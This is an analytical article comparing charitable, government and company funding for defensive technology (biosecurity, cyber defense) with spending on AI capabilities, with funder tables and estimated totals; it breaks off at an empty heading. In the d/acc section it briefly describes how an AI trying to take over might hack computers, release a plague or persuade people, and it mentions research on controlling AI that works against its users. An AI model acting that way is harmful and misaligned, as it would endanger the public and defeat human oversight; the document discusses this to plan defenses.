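# Funding for defensive technology compared with investment in AI capabilities

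## What is being compared, and the claim it is meant to test

Defensive technology is technology whose main use is to protect people or systems. Examples include software that finds and repairs security flaws, instruments that detect new pathogens in sewage, and filters that clean indoor air. The term does not cover weapons. Charities, governments and companies all pay for some defensive technology, but companies and investors spend much more on making artificial intelligence more capable. The two are compared because more capable AI may help people who want to break into computers or build pathogens. The spending ratio is the money that went into building more capable AI in a given year (the capability total) divided by the money that went into defense in the same year (the defense total). People who cite a high ratio are generally warning that protection will fall behind attack.

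### What counts as defensive technology

AI safety funding is money for making AI systems themselves reliable and governable. It overlaps with funding for defensive technology, and some funders support both, but it pays for different work. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit behind the company OpenAI, separates the two in its plans. Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, lists bio-resilience and cyber-resilience as areas of its grantmaking separate from AI model safety. Indoor air cleaning, which Zaremba puts under bio-resilience, is defensive technology because a filter removes a virus from a room whether the virus arose naturally or came from someone who misused a chatbot. Research on models that deceive their users is AI safety because it works on the model. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, calls this kind of work a "safety technology", meaning one that reduces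 the harm of another technology by modifying it, as carbon capture does for a fossil-fuel power plant.

Military procurement is easy to count as defensive technology by mistake because it is also called defense. Chatham House, the London policy institute, cites estimates that venture-backed defense startups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion between January and October 2025, more than double the total for 2024. Much of the investors' interest is in drones and battlefield software. GenAI.mil, a platform that the Pentagon launched in December 2025 to give its 3 million staff access to commercial AI models, is an example of military procurement. Such procurement may protect a country, but it may equally help that country attack another. A total for defensive technology that included these contracts would mostly measure rearmament.

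Starlink, the satellite internet service, falls in between. Vitalik Buterin, cofounder of the blockchain Ethereum, treats it in *My techno-optimism* (2023) as resilient infrastructure because it kept Ukraine connected during the war with Russia. Chatham House describes it as a dual-use system that enables Ukraine's cheap, disposable drones. Both descriptions are correct, so the main-use test can classify Starlink only after someone decides whose use to consider. Anyone who counts Starlink should say so, since one satellite network can cost more than a long list of grants.

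Buterin concedes that defensive technology has no sharp boundary. Nuclear weapons favor offense, he writes, while nuclear power is neutral, and a technology may play different roles over different time horizons. He thinks this ambiguity undermines the principle no more than arguments about taxation undermine the idea of freedom. That is a fair defense of a philosophy, but it helps less with adding up funding, because each dollar must be either counted or left out.

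### Differential technological development

The idea of deliberately favoring protective technology predates the present investment in AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named it in *Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper on threats to humanity's survival. He argues that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, somebody will probably develop it despite a ban, because the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance. A leaky ban is sometimes good enough, as with chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single breach of a ban on machines that copy themselves in the wild could end humanity. Bostrom thinks people can still influence how fast technologies develop and perhaps the order in which they arrive.

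So he proposes differential technological development, which he defines as "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies". He gives special weight to technologies that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, that means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, while delaying biological warfare agents and the means of spreading them. Grants for vaccines serve only the second half of the definition, accelerating beneficial technologies.

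Sandberg restates the principle with an emphasis on order: "Leverage risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing." (He traces the concept to Bostrom's 2014 book, but the 2002 paper already contains the name and definition.) Vaccines could have come before long-range sea voyages, and if they had, he argues, the New World would have escaped massive pandemics. This emphasis on order makes differential development hard to measure in dollars, because a year's spending doesn't show which technology will be ready first. A defense that costs a thousandth as much as the corresponding offense may still be ready before it.

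Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) later extended the principle to research policy. In *Differential technology development*, they suggest that governments and philanthropic funders could use it when they set research priorities, provided it is possible to foresee what a technology will do and to change when it arrives. They find that both are sometimes possible, which is a modest claim, and probably appropriately so.

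In the 2002 paper, Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies especially worth promoting. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that it could help against other risks, for instance by shortening the interval between dangerous nanotechnology and adequate defenses. Whether or not one shares that judgment, people who now use the ratio to treat every dollar of AI investment as a dollar for offense are adding an assumption that was not in the original idea.

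### d/acc

Buterin's essay of November 2023 turned the principle into a program called d/acc. Fortune (2023) described the essay as a 10,000-word response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had called for renewed enthusiasm about technology and markets. Buterin shares much of that enthusiasm and some of the outlook of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants to speed up all technology, but he disagrees about the direction technology should take. Some technologies make it easier to attack and others to defend, and he does not expect people pursuing profit to choose well between them.

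In his follow-up, *d/acc* (January 2025), Buterin expands the term as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". The requirement that technology be decentralized and democratic excludes some defenses. A state that fitted every citizen with a recording device might prevent many attacks, but Buterin would reject this because a state with that much power can itself become a danger. d/acc is therefore narrower than defensive technology, and a list of d/acc projects will miss some protective spending.

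In another respect it is wider. Buterin divides defense into the world of atoms and the world of bits, and each of those into two domains:

- Macro physical defense covers infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains fail. Buterin also files missile interceptors here, though he considers resilient infrastructure the more underrated of the two. A count that excludes weapons has to leave the interceptors out.
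- Micro physical defense, or bio-defense, covers air filtering, germ-killing far-ultraviolet light, rapid tests, vaccines, and early detection of epidemics through wastewater or public data.
- Cyber defense covers hardened operating systems, secure chips inside phones, and cryptography such as zero-knowledge proofs, which let a person prove a fact (citizenship, say) without revealing anything else.
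- Info defense deals with cases in which reasonable people may not agree on who the attacker is. Everyone can recognize the thief of a digital wallet; a misleading post is harder. His favorite example is Community Notes, a system on Twitter that displays the corrections which users across the political spectrum approve.

In the follow-up essay, Buterin ties three of the domains directly to AI. An AI trying to take over might hack computers, release a plague, or persuade people to trust it or to distrust one another. He matches these threats with cyber, bio and info defense, respectively.

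In the first essay, Buterin uses environmental examples to argue that deliberate funding can tilt the balance. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to make it recover. Solar panels became cheap, he says, because decades of public concern about the climate led engineers to work on them and companies and governments to fund the research. Later versions of a technology often repair the damage done by earlier ones, but only when people set out to make them do so. He also writes that "a medium amount of funding" could make the world far more resistant to airborne pandemics, but he gives no figure. He is close to this work, so he is not a disinterested source. The essay describes at length the projects of Balvi, a fund for airborne-disease research that began with a cryptocurrency windfall in 2021, and thanks its volunteers for their comments.

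The solar case partly supports him, because it shows that deliberate funding can speed up a chosen technology. But it was picked out after it had succeeded, and it concerns a product that households and power companies eventually wanted to buy. Much defensive technology has no such customers, a problem Buterin addresses in the 2025 essay. He describes public goods as projects that benefit very large groups but lack a natural business model, and he argues that d/acc produces a lot of them because avoiding central points of control rules out many ordinary ways of making money. Some of Balvi's grantees run successful businesses on open-source work, but he thinks others will need continuing support, and he spends a good part of the essay on methods for allocating it. He admits that the earlier methods had faults. Quadratic funding, which gives extra weight to projects with many small donors,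 tended to become a popularity contest in which visible applications won money and obscure but essential software got none.

The objection Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety, who argued that if very powerful AI is only a few years away, there is no time to build all these defenses, and somebody must also slow down the dangerous work. In response, he proposes legal liability for AI harms, including liability for the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks. If that proves too weak, he proposes a capability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. These measures would give defenders more time. So even Buterin, who founded d/acc, does not claim that funding alone would be enough, and the liability he describes would push companies to pay for security without any grants.

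### Who pays

On the defensive side, charities such as the OpenAI Foundation and Balvi make grants, often for work that has no paying customer. Governments pay for research, disease monitoring and emergency stockpiles from either health or military budgets, and Bostrom suggested in 2002 that a larger fraction of defense budgets should go to such programs. Companies spend mostly on protecting themselves. Zaremba observes that large firms can spend heavily on securing their own systems, and therefore wants the Foundation's money to go to important institutions that cannot.

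On the capability side, the hyperscalers (Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, the largest cloud and data-center companies) buy chips and build the data centers that house them. This spending on long-lived assets is capital expenditure, or capex. Frontier labs, which train the most capable general models, spend on computing power, data and researchers. Venture investors buy shares in the labs, and the labs use part of that money to rent computers from the hyperscalers, so the same dollar can appear in the accounts of all three.

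Zaremba reports that the OpenAI Foundation is finalizing more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience. The hyperscalers' capital spending runs to hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and $130 million is about 1/770 of each $100 billion. These figures give a sense of scale, but they are not a ratio of defensive to capabilities spending, because the grants come from a single funder and also cover model safety and the effects of AI on young people, and the capital spending also pays for data centers that run a great deal of ordinary cloud computing.

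### The argument behind the ratio

Set out in full, the reasoning from the ratio to the warning goes like this:

1. Spending on AI capabilities exceeds spending on defensive technology many times over.
2. Spending on AI capabilities helps attackers more than it helps defenders.
3. Money is what limits defense.
4. Therefore, defense will fall behind attack.

The conclusion also requires the pattern to last, which we can set aside here. The ratio is evidence only for premise 1. Companies presumably spend many times more on AI than anyone spends on lighthouses, but nobody concludes from this that ships will run aground. The same inference seems stronger for defense only because the reader already assumes premises 2 and 3.

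Premise 2 concerns the effects of the spending. Zaremba, who makes grants to reduce these risks, notes that AI can help defenders find and patch vulnerabilities as well as help attackers exploit them. If a better model helped both sides equally, the advance would generally count as neutral for security under the classification in Bostrom's paper, however much it cost. If it helped defenders more, capability spending would narrow the gap that the ratio is supposed to reveal. The answer probably differs between computer security and biology. It depends on the offense-defense balance, meaning how much an attacker must spend to do harm compared with what a defender must spend to prevent it, and the ratio of the two budgets gives no information about that balance.

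Owocki (2026) supports premise 3 in *The d/acc Ecosystem*, which asserts that d/acc has a funding problem and calls for an ecosystem to map, vet and pay for defensive projects. He was writing for Gitcoin, which runs grant rounds, so one would expect him to see the problem that way, though he may still be right. Buterin's essays give the premise mixed support. His hope for pandemic defense on a medium budget supports it, but his account of Covid does not. He complains that the World Health Organization failed for years to acknowledge that the disease is airborne, and a larger budget for air filters would not have corrected that. The terms of funding are a separate problem. Buterin notes that the leading projects in most d/acc fields, including vaccines, are proprietary, which reduces public trust in them.

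Defense could therefore keep up at a ratio of 1,000 if capable models serve defenders well or the most useful protections are cheap. Disaster is possible even at a ratio of 1 if a single successful attack is enough to cause it. Premise 1 depends very little on the exact ratio, since "many times over" is true at both 50 and 5,000. The exact figure matters only for further uses, such as following the gap from year to year or deriving a budget from it.

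## Counting charitable and government money for defense

A defense total has to combine grants and budgets that funders report in very different ways. One charity publishes every grant, another only a target for the year. The same procedure works for all of them:

1. List the funders, and note which activities each figure covers.
2. Choose the year. Charities mostly report by calendar year, but the US government's fiscal year 2026 began in October 2025 and the British one in April 2026.
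3. Use disbursements (money paid out during the year) where the funder publishes them. Otherwise use commitments, which are promises that may run for several years, and spread each one over its term.
4. Sort the grants by purpose and keep those whose main use is protection.
5. Remove regrants. If one charity funds a second charity that passes the money on, count it once.
6. State what is missing.

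### The AI safety funder bulletin

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) is a convenient starting list of charitable funders. Manifund runs an open platform where people propose projects and donors fund them. It updated the bulletin on November 1 and describes the numbers as "often best guesses based on public info". The amounts below are in millions of dollars.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
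|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Coefficient's forecast of its commitments |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Target in hiring materials, since taken down |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Upper limit for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | Target for the end of the year |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 64 | Recommendations from its main round |
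| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | 15 | 40 | Private communications |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Grants up to November, extrapolated |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | 10 | A pledge of €50 million over three to seven years |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Grants up to November, extrapolated |
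| Transformative AI Fund | 1 | 4 | Money left by its predecessor, plus fundraising |
| Sum | 566 | 1,852 | |

The sum more than triples from 2025 to 2026, but the figures for the two years rest on different kinds of evidence. Most of the 2025 column describes grants that funders had already made. In the 2026 column, only the rows for SFF, BlueDot and Manifund rest mainly on grants already recorded or recommended, and they total $83 million, less than 5 percent of the 2026 sum. Two funders also have a figure for 2026 but none for 2025, which exaggerates the growth. Astralis, for example, gave money before 2026, and it raised and deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months.

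Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, supplies more than half of the 2026 sum. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, through their foundation Good Ventures. Manifund lists Coefficient's $1 billion as AI safety money in its table but as money for "catastrophic risks", which could include pandemics, in its profile of Coefficient. Coefficient's own statements support the AI safety description. In Coefficient's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of that grantmaking writes that Coefficient is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026 to technical AI safety, security and field-building (training people and starting organizations), with a separate figure for biosecurity. A recruiting post from Coefficient, *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, also puts AI grants from Good Ventures at about $1 billion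 for the year, with more to come from other donors.

The basis is sound as far as purpose goes, but a reader can trace only about half of the expected billion dollars. In mid-October, the two Coefficient funds that Manifund tracks listed $287 million in grants for 2026. Three large grants were missing from that database: $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization; more than $70 million for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be working against their users; and $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. Adding them brings the total to about $527 million. The rest may well exist, since Coefficient committed $352 million in August alone and its database lags behind its decisions.

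The 2025 figure also depends on the source. Manifund's $409 million combines $324 million from Coefficient's fund for AI with $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient reports $351 million for its technical safety, security and field-building work that year. Because the year is already over, the $58 million difference is a fair indication of how precise these totals can be.

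Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy donors on where to give. Its $200 million figure for 2026 was a target, and it does not appear on any live page of Longview's website. Longview now says only that it expects 2026 to be "substantially bigger" than 2025, when it directed over $75 million across all causes. The running total on its website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June, and doubling that increase gives about $350 million for the year. But a few large gifts could account for the increase, and the second half of the year may not match the first.

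Several smaller rows have less obvious faults. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, plans to give "up to" $100 million across all its focus areas, which include animal welfare. Astralis aims to "mobilize" $100 million and had reached $60 million by August, but mobilized money may not have been granted yet. Manifund's row for AISTOF gives $40 million, but Manifund's own grant database, Trace, estimates $25 million. Schmidt Sciences closed three calls for AI safety proposals in 2026 and had announced no winners by November. Forecasts in general can also be wrong. SFF expected its main round to distribute between $14 million and $28 million but recommended $63 million.

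Manifund warns that some money appears in two rows, but this double counting has a limited effect on the 2026 sum. BlueDot and Manifund largely pass on other people's money, and Lightcone Commons pools gifts from donors who also give elsewhere. Moskovitz, whose foundation is Coefficient's main source of funds, also funds $29 million of SFF's main round. Removing that $29 million and the entire BlueDot, Manifund and Lightcone Commons rows would cut the sum by $93 million, or 5 percent, which is a rough ceiling on double counting from these sources. Longview's advisory work could add overlaps that outsiders can't trace, but they would have to be very large to matter as much as the doubts about Coefficient's row.

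Omissions, by contrast, make the bulletin's total too low. Trace covers more than 800 funders, compared with 13 in the bulletin, though most of the 800 are presumably small. The Future of Life Institute, which Manifund leaves out of its table, made $7 million in grants in 2025. An older estimate, in Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), suggests a larger gap. It put climate philanthropy at about $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, some 20 times its estimate of philanthropic funding for AI safety and security in 2024, which implies $450 million to $750 million for the latter. That range is hard to reconcile with the bulletin's $566 million for 2025, because Coefficient, the largest funder, more than doubled its AI commitments between 2024 and 2025. Either the bulletin misses a good deal of money or the factor of 20 was too rough. The second seems at least as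 likely, since the comparison was meant to persuade new donors that the field was short of funds.

### Commitments and payments

When a funder grows quickly, it commits much more each year than it pays out, because its grants can cover several years. Coefficient recently committed $70 million to Redwood over two years and $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress. A table of commitments counts the full $138 million in 2026, but spread evenly over their terms, the grants come to about $58 million a year.

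The same correction can be made to a whole portfolio if one assumes a typical term. Suppose every grant runs for two years and the funder pays half in each. Payments in a given year then equal half of that year's commitments plus half of the previous year's. Coefficient committed $168 million to its AI work in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and about $1 billion in 2026, so in millions of dollars:

- Payments in 2025: (351 + 168) / 2 = about 260
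- Payments in 2026: (1,000 + 351) / 2 = about 676

With three-year terms, the 2026 figure falls to (1,000 + 351 + 168) / 3, or about $506 million. These figures are illustrations, since Coefficient also makes grants that run for a year or less. Both methods would give the same answer if commitments were the same every year, but they differ here because commitments nearly tripled. The correction also has to include money from earlier years. Halving the 2026 commitments, for example, gives $500 million but leaves out the 2025 grants that Coefficient is still paying.

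The OpenAI Foundation's funding is harder to count because the foundation has announced several large sums that measure different things. The first five rows of the table are ordered from the most distant promise to money paid, and the last row gives the only figure for AI resilience alone.

| What the figure measures | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge, October 2025 | $25 billion | Health and AI resilience, with no time frame |
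| Plan, March 2026 | $1 billion in a year | All programs |
| Announced commitments, late September 2026 | $815 million | All programs |
| Approved grant agreements, late September 2026 | over $750 million | All programs |
| Payments, late September 2026 | nearly $200 million | All programs |
| Grants close to final, June 2026 | over $130 million | AI resilience only |

The $25 billion pledge can't go into a yearly total because the foundation set no time frame for it, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). Zaremba says only that the money will come "in the years ahead". Spread over ten years, it would be $2.5 billion a year, and over 25 years, $1 billion a year. Either figure would include research on diseases such as Alzheimer's, and the foundation has not divided the pledge between health and AI resilience.

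Accounts differ on when the foundation will grant the $1 billion. WTOP News reports that the foundation pledged to grant it "over the next year", which from March 2026 runs into 2027. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) places at least $1 billion in 2026 itself. Zaremba's June essay also gives the period as the next year, but that year starts three months later. Counting the $1 billion under 2026 therefore follows only Observer's account, and in all three accounts the sum covers every program the foundation runs.

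The figures for late September come from the trade publication Inside Philanthropy, as cited by Manifund. Inside Philanthropy also found that the foundation measures its one-year goal in approved agreements, so it could meet the goal before paying out most of the money. Manifund's estimate of $250 million for AI safety alone over the whole year looks high, since the foundation had paid out nearly $200 million across all its programs by late September. The estimate could still prove right if it counts commitments rather than payments.

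A defense total should exclude much of the OpenAI Foundation's giving, because it goes to other programs. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for open scientific datasets, on top of an earlier $100 million for work on Alzheimer's and other diseases. *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) names 163 American nonprofits that will share $50 million to explore how AI can help their communities. The OpenAI Foundation is also a partner in a $50 million program to improve city services (Rockefeller Foundation, 2026).

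The amount the foundation has paid for AI resilience since June is unknown. By November 1, the foundation had not published the list of grants that Zaremba described. The safest entry for 2026 is therefore a $130 million commitment, with a note that the foundation may have paid anywhere from none to most of it.

The earlier years are easier to count. In 2024 the foundation granted $7.6 million, according to its tax filing. Observer found two AI safety grants in the filing: $1 million for a safety fund at the Meridian Institute and $950,000 for alignment research at the University of California, Berkeley. In 2025 the foundation gave $40.5 million to 208 community nonprofits. Manifund correctly records zero for that year because none of that money was for AI safety.

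Wealth is an even worse guide to yearly giving than pledges. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI Foundation becomes largest U.S. charity with $167 billion in assets* (2026) summarizes a New York Times report on the foundation's latest tax filing; the $130 million is less than a thousandth of those assets. Forecasts of giving have the same weakness. TNW traces a widely repeated figure of $40 billion a year to an essay by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. She estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees had combined philanthropic assets of about $370 billion, so giving away a tenth each year would yield $37 billion. But the value of those assets depends on the value of the AI companies, and the donors are not required to give away a tenth each year.

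The source and purpose of each commitment also need checking. In September 2026 OpenAI committed $1 billion to cyber defense through its Daybreak program (The Straits Times, *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*, 2026), but that money comes from the company, not the foundation. Similarly, Coefficient's $1 billion for AI is separate from the $1 billion for 2026 that will go to global health charities, which is mentioned in Reid (2026), *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*.

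Choices like these substantially affect the bulletin's 2026 sum. Counting $676 million for Coefficient (assuming two-year grants), $130 million for the OpenAI Foundation and $75 million for Longview (the amount it directed in 2025) lowers the sum from $1.85 billion to about $1.28 billion, with the other ten rows unchanged. That is still more than twice the 2025 total, so the growth is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

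### From AI safety to defensive technology

The figures so far measure AI safety funding. Most of that money pays for alignment research (making AI systems do what people intend), policy work and field-building, none of which is defensive technology. The bulletin also omits most grants for defensive technology. Re-sorting the funding to identify defensive work requires checking what each grant will protect.

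Coefficient's past grants, as Coefficient Giving describes them, show how the sorting works:

- Theorem, now a startup, develops formal verification, a way to prove mathematically that software does what its specification requires. Its tools are meant to make code written by AI safe to use, so it counts as defensive technology.
- Cybench, a set of tests from Stanford University, measures how well AI models can hack. Government institutes use it to assess models before release, which makes it AI safety work, although defenders may learn from the results.
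- Redwood Research's work on controlling AI models is AI safety.
- The RAND Corporation studies how to prevent the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. This grant could go either way. The research protects a computer system from thieves, but the system is an AI model and the purpose is to keep the model out of the wrong hands.

Training courses for AI safety researchers are field-building, and most policy grants are easy to recognize, but funders rarely divide their totals into these categories. Coefficient's $351 million for 2025 covers technical safety, security and field-building together. If a tenth of its expected $1 billion for 2026 went to projects like Theorem, that $100 million would considerably change a total for defensive technology. Without a breakdown, the careful choice is to leave all of this money out of a narrow total and say so.

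The re-sorting adds most in biosecurity. Coefficient Giving reports $30 million in biosecurity grants for 2024, $65 million for 2025 and more than $150 million for 2026 up to September. Some of this money surely pays for research and policy rather than technology such as sensors or air filters, so the figures somewhat overstate spending on defensive technology. They are still the best yearly totals for such technology from any large charity in the bulletin. They are rising quickly but from a small base, and the AI portfolio received five times as much in both 2024 and 2025.

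The OpenAI Foundation's $130 million in resilience grants covers four areas, of which only bio-resilience and cyber-resilience are defensive technology. We count $65 million, assuming an equal split among the four. There is no evidence for an equal split, and the true figure could easily be $30 million or $100 million, but counting all of the money or none of it would be a worse guess.

The count should also include donors from cryptocurrency, such as Balvi, which funds airborne-disease research, and Gitcoin, which runs funding rounds for d/acc projects. The totals at the end of the section omit both, so they are too low by an unknown amount. Past announcements are not a substitute for yearly totals. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of Jed McCaleb, who made his fortune in cryptocurrency, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety. Manifund reports that the money seems not to have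 materialized and that the announcement has disappeared from the fund's website. Counting the announced $20 million would therefore overstate the field's funding every year.

Funding reported by incubators is also easy to miscount. Halcyon Futures helps start organizations in AI safety, cybersecurity and biosecurity, and reports that they have raised $500 million in follow-on funding. That money came from other investors and donors over several years, so counting it under Halcyon would count it twice and assign it to the wrong years.

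Coefficient also buys shares in companies that work on AI and biosecurity. By default it donates the shares to a malaria charity, according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), so that its policy grants stay independent of any financial interest in those companies. Coefficient expects the investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027. It makes sense to count a share purchase as defense funding in the year it happens, provided the company makes something defensive, and to exclude any later proceeds because they will pay for bed nets.

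### Government programs

A government budget, like a charity's promise, passes through stages. In the United States, the president requests money, Congress appropriates an amount that may be higher or lower, agencies sign contracts, and the Treasury pays as the work proceeds. News stories often quote the request, which is the least useful of the four figures. Outlays, the payments themselves, correspond to a charity's disbursements. If an agency doesn't report outlays by program, the appropriation is a reasonable substitute for programs that continue at a steady level.

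In October 2026 the British government committed £100 million, without a schedule, to an AI Biosecurity Lab that will use AI to detect biological threats and speed up vaccines and treatments. The headline figure in Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab* is that £100 million in dollars. The official statement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, also includes up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, largely as credits for using their models and computers. Adding the two gives a total of up to £300 million, three times the public money.

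The government did not say how many years its £100 million would cover. Spread over three years, it would be about $45 million a year, and over five years, about $27 million. The lab was announced in the autumn, so hardly any of the money can have paid for work in 2026. The government also wants charities to contribute later, and their grants could then be counted twice, once in the lab's budget and once in the charities' accounts.

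The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, set up a fund for independent research called the Alignment Project, which includes private money. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* puts the total at more than £27 million, or $34 million, so OpenAI's share is about 22 percent. Other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and AISTOF. Schmidt Sciences and AISTOF also have their own rows in the funder bulletin, so anyone who enters the whole fund as British government spending and then adds the bulletin will count their contributions twice. The fund pays for alignment research, so it belongs under AI safety.

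ARIA, Britain's agency for high-risk research, gave its Safeguarded AI program £59 million over several years. The program aimed to use mathematical proofs to guarantee that AI systems behave safely in settings such as power grids. It too is closer to AI safety than to defensive technology, although a power grid controller that was proven safe would also protect people from dangers other than faulty AI. Even if the program and the Alignment Project had spent all their money in a single year, they would have added only about $113 million to a total that includes AI safety.

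The clearest government example of defensive technology is the AI Cyber Challenge run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Teams competed to build systems that find and repair flaws in widely used software without human help. DARPA awarded $29.5 million in prizes in stages over two years, but only the $8.5 million awarded at the final in August 2025 counts as 2025 funding. These figures exclude the cost of running the competition. A newer program, AI Forge, which DARPA runs with the National Science Foundation, offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year of research on making AI systems understandable and controllable. It falls under AI safety, and its payments will mostly come in 2027 because the current call closed to first applications in November 2026.

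The totals below do not include the running costs of the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or the European Union's programs for cybersecurity and health emergencies. The first two mostly test AI models, so they would mainly affect a total that includes AI safety. The European programs could add substantially to any total, but their money is spread across several multi-year budgets, and much of the cybersecurity spending has little to do with AI.

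US biodefense funding is much larger than anything mentioned so far. Three health department programs make up its core. BARDA, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, pays companies to develop vaccines, drugs and tests for attacks and pandemics. Project BioShield buys such products when they have no commercial market, and the Strategic National Stockpile stores medicines and equipment for emergencies. In fiscal year 2024, Congress appropriated about $1.015 billion for BARDA, $825 million for BioShield and $980 million for the stockpile. Together, these come to $2.82 billion, five times the bulletin's total for 2025. The full federal amount is higher, because this sum excludes biodefense work by the Pentagon and the National Institutes of Health.

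Whether this money belongs in the comparison depends on what the comparison is for. A stockpiled smallpox vaccine is defensive technology by the main-use test. But the stockpile dates from 1999 and the other two programs from the years after the anthrax letters of 2001, and most of their money would be there even if nobody had trained a language model. They should be included when measuring how well protected a country is, but mostly left out when measuring how people have responded to AI. A fair comparison gives both totals and labels them.

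A table of appropriations can also omit cuts. In August 2025 the health department announced that it would wind down 22 BARDA projects on mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. These vaccines matter for defense because manufacturers can adapt them quickly to a new virus. BARDA's appropriation for the year did not shrink as a result.

### Totals for 2025 and 2026

The choices above give three totals for each year, all in US dollars. The last two columns include $2.82 billion for the three American biodefense programs, which is the 2024 appropriation used for both years.

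| Total | 2025 | 2026 | 2025 with US biodefense | 2026 with US biodefense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $56 million | $108 million | $2.9 billion | $2.9 billion |
| Middle | $74 million | $215 million | $2.9 billion | $3.0 billion |
| High | $640 million | $2.1 billion | $3.5 billion | $5.0 billion |

The low total spreads Coefficient's biosecurity commitments over two years, which gives $48 million for 2025 and $108 million for 2026. For 2025 it also includes the $8.5 million in DARPA prizes. It leaves out the OpenAI Foundation, whose payments for resilience are unknown.

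The middle total counts Coefficient's biosecurity grants in the year Coefficient committed the money. It also adds $65 million for the OpenAI Foundation in 2026, assuming the foundation splits its money equally among its four areas. This total is the best estimate here of charitable and government money for defensive technology, excluding the large biodefense programs. It is more likely to be too low than too high because Coefficient's 2026 biosecurity figure only runs to September, and the total leaves out the crypto donors and Coefficient's entire AI portfolio, including any grants that pay for secure software.

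The high total includes every row of the funder bulletin at face value, plus Coefficient's biosecurity grants, the DARPA prizes in 2025 and all of Britain's £100 million in 2026. It is a broader measure, covering what charities and governments promised for AI safety and defensive technology together, and anyone who uses it should describe it that way. With the three substitutions suggested earlier, the 2026 figure would be about $1.6 billion.

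Without American biodefense funding, the high total for 2026 is about 20 times the low one, mostly because the high total counts AI safety and the low one doesn't. The exact timing of Coefficient's payments matters far less. With biodefense included, the high total is only 1.7 times the low one, because three programs that began long before the current AI boom affect the totals more than nearly any other choice about what to count.

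## Deciding whether company and commercial security money counts

The totals so far leave out company money, which could be much larger. Without the older American biodefense programs, the middle estimate for defensive technology was $74 million in 2025 and $215 million in 2026. OpenAI pledged nearly five times the 2026 figure on a single day in September. People who think the defense total is too low also point to safety staff at AI labs, venture investment in security start-ups, and what organizations everywhere spend to protect their own computers.

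### Donated products and services

AI companies mostly support defenders in kind, with goods or services instead of cash. OpenAI commits $1 billion in subsidized access, training, technical support and partnerships in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). Daybreak gives vetted defenders AI models that find security flaws and help repair them. It prioritizes organizations with small security budgets, such as water utilities, electric grid operators, local governments, community banks and the maintainers of open-source software (code anyone may use and modify).

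OpenAI wants recipients to use up the $1 billion within six months of September 3, 2026, which means by early March 2027. At a steady pace, they would use about $660 million in 2026. The real figure is probably lower, because a small utility has to apply, get approval and train somebody before it can use much. Doubling the $1 billion would not give a sound yearly rate, since OpenAI has promised nothing beyond the six months.

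The makeup of the $1 billion is less clear. OpenAI's announcement first divides it among access, training, support and partnerships, but later describes all of it as subsidized access. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) describes it as credit for OpenAI's own products. The difference affects how much OpenAI spends, because it has to pay staff to provide training but can honor credits with computing time.

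Anthropic began a similar program, *Project Glasswing* (2026), in April. It offers up to $100 million in credits for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company considered too good at hacking to release generally. It also gives $4 million in cash: $2.5 million through the Linux Foundation to two open-source security groups, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. In August, Anthropic added another $35 million in credits for securing open-source projects, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). That announcement also mentions the earlier $4 million, which could be counted twice by mistake.

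#### What a credit is worth

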